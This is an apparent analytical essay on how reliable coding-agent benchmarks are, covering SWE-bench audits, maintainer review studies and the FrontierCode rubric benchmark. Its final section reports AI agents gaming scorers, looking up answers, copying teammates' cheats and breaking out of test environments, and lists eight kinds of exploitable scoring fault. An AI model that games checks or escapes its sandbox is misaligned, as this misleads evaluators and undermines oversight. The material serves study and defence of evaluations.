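On the public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Changes in how people ran the models probably explain some of this rise, and could explain a large part of it. The 23.3% is GPT-5's score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, but a version of the paper by Deng and colleagues reports 41.8% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

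OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then examined the flagged tasks:

| | AI agents, with a researcher's final judgement | Experienced engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers per task | Several independent agent runs, then one researcher | Five engineers |
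| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the public set | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with tests that check too little as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers and the agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. The agents, which were cheaper, seem to have done reasonably well, although they found fewer of the tests that let incomplete work through. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as stated.

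The audit classed 34.1% of the tasks as broken, leaving 65.9% sound, so the model with the top score of 80.3% must have passed at least 14 points' worth of tasks classed as broken. Tests that check too little could explain up to 9.4 of those points. For the other 5 or more, the model must have guessed unstated requirements or remembered the answers, unless the engineers were wrong to call those tasks broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

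OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published no verdicts on individual tasks after either audit. Without those verdicts, other evaluators can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores, or check OpenAI's judgments.

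### Would anyone merge the patches?

A patch can fully resolve an issue and still be unacceptable to maintainers. They will have to work with the code for years, so they care whether it is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and comes with documentation and tests.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 points). METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks. None was fit to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

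All four passing patches lacked adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one didn't work properly even though it passed the tests. Still, the staff estimated that a person would need only 26 minutes on average to make each one mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole task. In one case, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. Its function behaved the same as the human-written one, and METR estimated that the remaining work would take 15 minutes.

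Four passing patches from one model are very little evidence. The reviewers were not maintainers and knew an AI had written the code. Both projects also have unusually high standards, so an agent might do better on code that fewer people depend on.

METR published a stronger study in March 2026. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR mixed in 47 of the historical human patches and didn't tell the maintainers who wrote each patch. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

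The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the same projects had merged them all years earlier. They judged 85% to be at least 80% of the way to a mergeable state, so most of the rejected patches were nearly good enough. Maintainers evidently disagree about the final details or change their minds.

METR corrected for this by treating 68% as full marks. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests. METR counted any AI patch that failed the tests as rejected by maintainers.

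On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 points higher than their merge rates before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the correction. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

The correction is uncertain. With 47 human patches, the standard error of the 68% is about 7 points, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 20 points if the true figure were 61%, and about 27 if it were 75%. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. They might have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and judged those more leniently. But METR also told them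 to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. That is probably one reason this study found many mergeable patches and the earlier one found none. Another is that the human fixes were shorter, averaging about 17 lines here and more than 500 in the earlier study.

### Reasons for rejection

Some rejected patches had passed the tests but failed to fix the bug or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude 4 Opus had a hardly higher merge rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it produced patches whose only fault was poor quality for many problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was markedly worse than that of the Anthropic models, a difference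 that test scores did not show.

The study provides only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the leading model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. The gap itself, however, appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

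METR also used the results to estimate the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when tests graded the work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are uncertain because SWE-bench has few long tasks, but the sevenfold difference shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of grader.

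METR's most important caveat is that the agents had only one attempt. Human developers usually revise and resubmit a pull request after reviewers comment on it, and many of the faults the maintainers found would take minutes to correct. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and it thinks better instructions might remove much of the problem. The maintainers also reviewed the code without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap for current models could be quite different.

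Results from ordinary pull requests look better for agents. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) examined pull requests meant to make code run faster and found that projects had merged 57% of agents' requests and 65% of people's. This gap is much smaller than METR's, but merging is a looser standard here, since half of the agents' merged requests went in within about two minutes, hardly enough time for a careful review. Rejections can also be misleading. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), some of agents' pull requests go unmerged because reviewers abandon them, somebody else has already submitted the same change, or nobody wanted the feature.

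### How often do the tests reject good patches?

METR and OpenAI seem to contradict each other on how often tests reject correct patches. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 AI patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, mostly tests that could reject correct solutions.

Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose its tasks. A bad test makes models fail, so tasks that a strong model fails will have a much higher share of bad tests than the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the full set would be 16.4%. METR's sample was not random either, and with only one case in 27, the true rate could easily be anywhere up to about 19%.

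OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, whether or not a model had written one. METR counted patches that should have passed the tests but failed. A weak model may write a wrong patch for a task with an unfair test, and that task would then count in OpenAI's figure but not in METR's. METR's maintainers were also strict, as their reviews of human patches showed, so they may have rejected some patches that OpenAI's engineers would have called correct.

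Unfair tests matter more as models improve. A model that scores 58% on SWE-bench Verified fails 210 tasks, so even if it fails all 82 flawed tasks, they account for less than half of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, and flawed tasks could account for most of those unless it passed some of them by memorising the fixes. METR could therefore ignore wrongly rejected patches without much effect on its averages, but OpenAI was right to worry about them for the highest-scoring models.

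The two kinds of error partly cancel out in a total score. Suppose a model passes 350 of the 500 tasks, and 11% of those patches are wrong, as Wang and colleagues estimate. Those wrong patches raise its score by nearly 8 points. If the model also wrote good patches for half of the 82 flawed tasks and the tests rejected them all, that would lower its score by about 8 points, leaving the total of 70% almost exactly right. This cancellation is unreliable when comparing two models, because a model that has memorised the historical fixes will use the expected function names and pass the unfair tests, while an equally able model that hasn't seen the fixes will fail.

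### What developers use now

METR's 343 reviews cover five models, and evaluating a sixth would require a new set of reviews, so developers still rely mainly on automated tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, still has a page for its *SWE-bench Verified* results but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both added footnotes about memorisation to their SWE-bench scores in 2026 but went on publishing the scores. Developers have also begun to quote their own private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, but it gave no results for rival models and did not explain how it had checked the tasks. Outsiders cannot check such a test for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in the public ones.

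Newer public benchmarks are replacing both versions. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which announces a model from the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a table of five benchmarks that includes neither Verified nor Pro. One of the five is FrontierCode. Open-source maintainers wrote down what would make a patch mergeable for that benchmark, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

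*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) takes a similar approach with 100 tasks that working engineers wrote from scratch, so no historical fix exists for a model to have memorized. Each task has its own weighted criteria. A program can check most of them, and some are compulsory because a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. The grader must give the engineer's solution full marks and the untouched code none. For nearly half of the tasks, it must also correctly classify a set of trial patches, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and deliberate cheats. Seven models scored between 32% and 67%. Pigott published 24 of the tasks and kept the rest private.

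## Paying reviewers once: the FrontierCode benchmark

METR's maintainers judged finished patches, so their verdicts can't be reused for the next model. Cognition, the maker of Devin, paid maintainers to write down in advance what they would accept, so that a program could apply their standards to any number of models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting benchmark as a test of whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch.

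More than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source repositories wrote 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. That makes at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, before anyone had tested a model. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, that work would cost at least $600,000.

Writing rubrics in advance saves reviewers time only if many patches need grading. Cognition runs each model five times per task at every reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks, so a model with four settings produces 3,000 patches. If a maintainer took 20 minutes to review each patch, one model would take 1,000 hours, and six models would take as long as writing the rubrics did. But METR used only about 60 AI patches per model. At that rate, 6,000 hours of reviewing would cover 300 models, although each result would be much less precise. Rubrics therefore mainly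 suit those who need a lot of grading, such as a developer that tests every new version of its model.

### What the grader checks

The agent receives a short description of the task, about a third the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on testing and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. The grader then applies the maintainer's rubric, using six kinds of check:

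| Question | How the grader answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It runs ordinary software tests on the new code |
| Does it solve the problem in an unexpected but valid way? | A language model adapts the tests to the patch, and the program then runs them |
| Does the project still build and pass its style checks? | It runs the project's own commands |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
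| Does the patch change only what it should? | It limits the files and the number of lines changed, and a model may check where the changes fall |
| Is the code well written? | A model judge reads the patch with a written criterion |

Adapting the tests could have let good solutions pass the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests imported a function that the description never named. But the model might change the tests so much that a solution with a real fault passes. Running the agent's tests on the old code catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. This check is not conclusive, since a test that calls a new function will fail on the old code simply because the function doesn't exist there.

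Each criterion is either a blocker, which a patch must pass for a maintainer to merge it, or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. For example, if the criteria are worth ten points in total, a patch that passes every blocker but loses three points for style scores 70%, while one that fails only a one-point blocker scores zero instead of 90%.

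In practice, the blockers affect the score far more than the finer criteria do. Cognition reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 passed all the blockers in 57.6% of cases on the full set and had an average score of 53.8%. If both figures come from the same runs, patches that passed the blockers earned 93% of the available points on average.

A language model marks roughly 60% of the benchmark's 3,000 criteria, according to a contributor who writes as swyx, in a Hacker News discussion started by streamer45. The maintainer chooses the criteria, but the model's own biases can affect its judgment of whether they are met.

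### A warning that scored zero

Cognition has published one task in detail, from the C++ project jsonschema. The agent must write a function, LOG_WARNING(), that prints "warning:" followed by a message to standard error, whether or not the user has asked for detailed output. It must then use this function for every warning in the codebase.

Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through a single call to LOG_WARNING(). Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest with the older std::cerr. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would accept both versions. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING() to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file, and the rest will still go to the screen. Using a single call is a blocker criterion, so the patch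 scores zero.

A maintainer could reasonably refuse to merge this code, and ordinary tests would have missed the problem. It is less clear that the code deserves a zero, because one review comment would probably fix it. FrontierCode gives the same score to a patch that doesn't work at all. A commenter in streamer45's thread suggested measuring how much feedback a model needs before its patch is acceptable.

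### Trying to break the rubric

Rubrics are harder to debug than software tests. Two patches may both work and still deserve different scores, so the rubric's author has to check that the better one gets the higher score. Lu and colleagues describe a procedure for this, called hardening.

The author first explains the reason for each criterion, then tries to pass with deliberately wrong or incomplete work, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. In the LOG_WARNING task, for example, the author might replace the warnings in only one file. If the bad patch passes, the rubric is incomplete. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one, and if the grader rejects it, the rubric is too rigid. Devin looks for further ways to cheat.

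Next, the task's author writes four solutions meant to reach different scores between 0 and 100%. If one meant to earn 30% gets 80%, the weights are probably wrong or a criterion is missing. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the finished task, and most tasks go back for revision. Researchers also solve a random selection of tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

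This is much more than most benchmark authors do, and it addresses the problem that a scoring program checks only for what its author thought of. It can't eliminate that problem, because the author and Devin still have to think of the cheats, and a model trained against the rubric would try far more solutions than they did.

### The launch scores

Lu and colleagues report results for the 50 hardest tasks (Diamond), the 100 hardest (Main) and all 150 (Extended). Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three sets, with 13.4%, 34.3% and 51.8%. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37% on the three sets.

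Because each set contains the previous one, we can work out how Opus 4.8 did on each third of the tasks. It scored about 87% on the easiest 50, 55% on the middle 50 and 13% on the hardest 50. Cognition's headline figure was the 13.4% on the hardest tasks, which makes the model look far less capable than its 51.8% average across all the tasks does. Both figures are accurate, but reporting only the hardest third would lower a model's score on any benchmark.

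The Diamond scores are also imprecise. With 50 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of a pass rate of 13.4% would be about 5 points. Averaging five attempts reduces this error but doesn't remove the part that comes from the choice of tasks. When a Hacker News reader asked why the charts had no error bars, swyx replied that each task has 20 to 40 criteria and that reliable intervals would take 50 or more runs. Having many criteria does little to make the scores more precise when failing one blocker cancels all the others. Another reader noticed that Opus 4.8 had scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium, which looks like noise.

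Cognition reports each model's score at its best effort setting. This is similar to publishing the best of ten variants, though on a smaller scale, and it favours models with more settings. In the thread, swyx said that internal checks had found no meaningful effect on the ranking, but acknowledged that readers would have to take this on trust.

One day after the benchmark's release, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, announced that Claude Fable 5 had raised the best Diamond score from 13.4% to 29.3%. The maintainers had been paid for their work beforehand, so none of them had to read its patches. Anthropic cited the benchmark in its own announcement of the model.

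### Looked-up solutions and harder tasks

The tasks are private, but some of the solutions are public, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the change the project itself made. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 still allows legitimate internet use but gives a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

Such a rule is needed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find it, for example by searching the project's history. However, copying the project's own change wouldn't guarantee full marks on FrontierCode. According to Cognition, the reference solution differed from that change in 60% of the original tasks.

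Scores from the first two versions are not comparable. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main at launch, but *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.5% under version 1.1. The paper labels its figures pass rates, which tend to be a few points higher than scores, but that probably explains only part of the rise. Giving zero to more runs would lower scores, so it can't explain any of the rise.

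Version 2.0 followed in October 2026, less than five months after the launch. Maintainers again spent over 40 hours on each task, so the experts had not really been paid only once. The new tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blocking criteria. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The latest published comparison shows how much this spread the models out:

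| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

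The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 11 points to 28. Some of the new difficulty comes from what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a user reports a bug in one part of the program, and the rubric requires the agent to find and fix the same bug in another part.

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI objected to tests for bugs that the task description didn't mention. FrontierCode also has requirements that aren't stated, but Cognition argues that an agent can be expected to infer them from the instructions and the code. The distinction is fair, since good engineers do check for related bugs, but someone has to apply it to each task, and outsiders can't see whether Cognition has done so correctly.

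### What does the 81% refer to?

Lu and colleagues state the announcement's most striking claim about accuracy in two ways. They first write that FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, they write that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", and they define misclassification to include false negatives as well.

Cutting false positives by 81% is different from cutting all errors by 81%. Suppose an older grader wrongly accepts 100 patches and wrongly rejects another 100. The first cut leaves 19 wrong acceptances and possibly all 100 wrong rejections, or 119 errors in total. The second leaves 38 errors. Both claims can be true of the same comparison only if false negatives also fell by 81%.

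Both figures depend on knowing which patches were good. Lu and colleagues say they analysed agents' runs, but they don't report a blind review like METR's, which would be the natural way to test their statement that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the rubric. Maintainers would still reject some patches that met even a very good rubric, given how many already merged human patches METR's maintainers rejected.

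The announcement also calls FrontierCode's scores the most accurate ranking currently available. A lower error rate isn't enough to show that, because a ranking's accuracy also depends on the number of tasks and how well they represent other work. The hardening procedure is a good reason to expect fewer grading errors than in SWE-Bench Pro, but the 81% figure is harder to rely on.

### A benchmark maker with models to sell

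Cognition sells a coding agent and trains its own models, so it optimises models as well as evaluating them. When it launched SWE-2 in September 2026, the first result it advertised was a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes this score as within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost.

One Hacker News commenter thought Cognition must have designed the benchmark honestly because its own model, SWE-1.6, did so badly on it. That was reasonable evidence in June. A month later the company released SWE-1.7, which scored 42.3% on version 1.1, against 9.4% for SWE-1.6. Pan and colleagues say they applied the principles behind FrontierCode in training. Much of the improvement came from starting with a stronger model, Kimi K2.7, which scored 30.1% before Cognition's training. That training added 12.2 points on FrontierCode, compared with 8.8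 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.3 on SWE-Bench Multilingual. Cognition may have trained for its own test, or it may have worked hardest on the code quality that the other tests don't measure.

The results for SWE-2 look better for Cognition, because the gains from its training carried over to the harder tasks in version 2.0. Cognition built SWE-2 from Kimi K3, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. That steady lead is evidence against overfitting to the older test, even though SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models in the table. SWE-2 could still have learned to suit Cognition's style of grading, which both versions share. Cognition also deserves some credit for publishing its own model's fall in the rankings.

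Cognition also has ties to other developers on its leaderboard. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), FrontierCode co-author Silas Alberti praises Claude Fable 5's work inside Devin. Cognition therefore has a commercial interest in the results of a test that only it can inspect, though none of this shows that anyone biased the benchmark.

### Should the tasks be public?

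At launch, Lu and colleagues said they had no current plans to release the tasks because they wanted to avoid contamination. When asked on Hacker News whether Cognition planned to publish them, swyx answered "yep". However, swyx expected a public version to saturate very quickly and was keener on a private one based on business customers' problems.

The case for secrecy is strong. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly because models had seen its solutions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives an earlier example in which GPT-4 solved all ten old problems from a programming competition site but none of ten recent ones. The paper also draws on economic models in which hiding part of the scoring rule improves behaviour, because cautious workers who don't know which measure will determine their pay spread their effort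 across all of them. Similarly, a developer that didn't know whether a test would cover finding clauses or explaining them would have a reason to work on both.

But OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because part of that benchmark was public. With private tasks, outsiders have to trust the evaluator to find its own mistakes and admit them. Truong and colleagues warn that a private company might shape a test, even subtly, to favour its clients or affiliated models.

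They propose that the evaluator withhold a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring thresholds, but publish what the benchmark is meant to measure, how it is scored and the evidence that it is valid. Their model is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with exams has a limit. Pupils forget most of an exam and rarely pass it on, but testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to the developer's servers, and the developer could store the questions and train on them later. Private tasks therefore also need either a guarantee from the developer that it won't do this or regular replacement.

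FrontierCode goes about halfway towards this proposal. Cognition has published its grading methods, its hardening procedure and a worked example, but much less evidence that the scores match maintainers' decisions. Epoch AI lists the results but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so its page is not an independent check. Cognition could let an outside auditor see the tasks in confidence and have maintainers review a sample of patches blind. At 20 minutes each, 300 reviews would take 100 hours, less than 2% of the time spent writing the original tasks.

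## Agents that satisfy the scorer without doing the task

Before releasing FrontierCode, Cognition had task authors try to cheat on their own tasks. Few other makers of agent benchmarks seem to have been as careful. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight well-known agent benchmarks with a program that solved none of the tasks. It scored 100% or close to it on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistance, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

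The weak point in these benchmarks was the scoring program. A chatbot can only return an answer, but an agent can run commands and change files. If the agent can access the scoring program, it may be able to change its own score.

### Eight kinds of fault

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe a larger audit by the Berkeley team and sort the faults into eight classes:

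| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the correct answers during the test |
| Running the agent's material | The scorer executes code or data that the agent supplied |
| Suggestible model judge | The judge can mistake text in an answer for instructions |
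| Weak matching | The scorer looks for certain words and ignores the rest |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task, such as whether an answer exists |
| Misplaced trust | The scorer relies on results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

The simple checks described earlier for a lease summary match too loosely. A page containing only the two parties' names and "180 days" would pass all of them. Some real scorers have been even looser. Kang reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that an agent that did nothing outscored OpenAI's o3-mini on the TAU-bench benchmark.

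The Berkeley team automated its audit with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list the faults and write a program that scores as high as possible without solving any of the tasks. The program has to enter the benchmark in the normal way and may use only information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack found 219 faults in ten benchmarks, and its programs got near-perfect scores on nine of them, including OSWorld.

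Most of the faults affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Those affecting every task caused most of the damage, so a benchmark's maker could fix dozens of individual tasks and leave the total score just as easy to fake.

The team also had a second agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack usually found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable because their basic design was flawed. On the four sounder benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and the web-browsing test WebArena, though a stronger attacker than BenchJack might still find exploits there. The process needs little human labour, and a benchmark's maker pays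 for it only once, so it is much cheaper than having experts grade every answer.

### Possible exploits and published scores

None of this shows that developers obtained their published scores by exploiting these faults. BenchJack could study the whole benchmark beforehand, and its only aim was a high score. A model that routinely exploited a fault covering every task would score close to 100%, but the best result on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI audited the benchmark in early 2026.

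A score of that size could still include some cheating. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

Records of past tests are better evidence of how common this is. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched such records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded through solution contamination in at least 0.1% of runs and through grader gaming in at least 0.2%. On an internal security benchmark, the rate of grader gaming was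 4.8%, because agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the weakness the task was about.

A rate of 0.3% would hardly matter for most comparisons, but an average over many models can hide a larger effect on one. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, CAISI found four runs in which a model had looked up the solution online. GPT-5 accounted for three, o3 for one, and the other nine models for none. Hamin and Edelman describe their rates as lower bounds, since a search can miss cases.

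### Cheating without being told to

The models in CAISI's records cheated unprompted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much the rate of cheating can depend on the task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated every time. In another case, METR asked it for a fast program, and it found the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that instead.

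METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. Wang, Li and colleagues cite METR's result as "more than 30% of evaluation runs" without mentioning that it applies only to RE-Bench.

Misunderstanding can't explain all of these cases. After o3 had planned one of its cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Clearer instructions didn't help much on one task that METR tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the figures. With the original instructions, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs. When METR told it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 19 of 20, though a difference of three runs may be luck.

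People who did METR's tasks also had a financial reason to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. This comparison makes people look slightly more honest than they were, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

Newer models have continued to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one study tried to get around the rules of security tests. *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026) describes how OpenAI models broke out of their test environment in July 2026 to try to cheat on a security benchmark.

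### Copying a teammate's cheat

Most of these tests involve one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments to find out whether agents copy each other's cheating. The programming problems came from ImpossibleBench, so each had a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task.

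When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. A program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the problem was a sentence telling teams that only the visible tests decided whether the program accepted their code. Among team agents given this sentence, 33% cheated in the first round, even though the record held nothing to copy. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Vaid also gave the sentence to agents working alone, and 30 of 68 cheated.

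Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated as well. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission, and that the code itself shows a way to pass, whatever its label. Both explanations may be right. Timing also mattered. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it.

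Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the study's 20,111 agents were a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid counts an agent again for each round it worked, so the evidence is narrower than it appears from the total. Agents also had no honest way to pass the problems, so cheating was probably much more common than in ordinary work.

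It is unclear how long the habit of cheating lasts. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

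When a cheap scorer wrongly passes one piece of work, many more false positives can follow. If an agent works alone, the mistake affects one score, but a team of agents may treat the wrongly passed work as an example. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

### The cost of catching it

To find out how an agent earned its score, somebody has to examine its transcript, the record of what it wrote and did. CAISI warns that reading transcripts by hand can be prohibitively slow and that spot checks may miss rare cheating. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and an expert needs 20 minutes to read each transcript. Reading them all would take more than 3,300 hours. Reading a random sample of 100 would take about 33 hours, but the sample would have only about a one in four chance of including any cheating.

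The usual compromise is to have a model screen the transcripts and an expert read those it flags. If the model flags 300, the expert needs 100 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $10,000, or a dollar per run, compared with a tenth of a cent for the automated grader in the earlier example. The expert also doesn't see any cheating the model misses.

METR used two filters to find such runs in its 2025 study. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected suspiciously high scores. HCAST caps its scores, so a second model searched the transcripts instead. Both methods raised many false alarms, which METR's staff had to check by hand. To compare the methods, METR applied both to the same set of runs by an older Claude model. The score check found three real cases and the model found four, including two that the score check also found. If the methods miss cases independently, the standard estimate of the total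 is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. The numbers are far too small to trust that estimate, but METR thought it might have missed a significant amount.

Better screening is possible. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for measuring reward hacking, found that a model judge was very good at spotting clear cases and that hidden tests added little. Unclear cases still need someone who knows the task, since a surprisingly high score may come from a clever solution or a trick. METR also had to decide whether o3 was cheating when it searched for an answer file that didn't exist, and concluded that it was.

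Some searches cover too many transcripts for people to do the first reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, led Anthropic to three incidents but missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. People would have needed about 1,500 years of full-time work to review these at 20 minutes each. The wider search found nothing else as serious, although that conclusion depends on Claude's review of transcripts from Claude.

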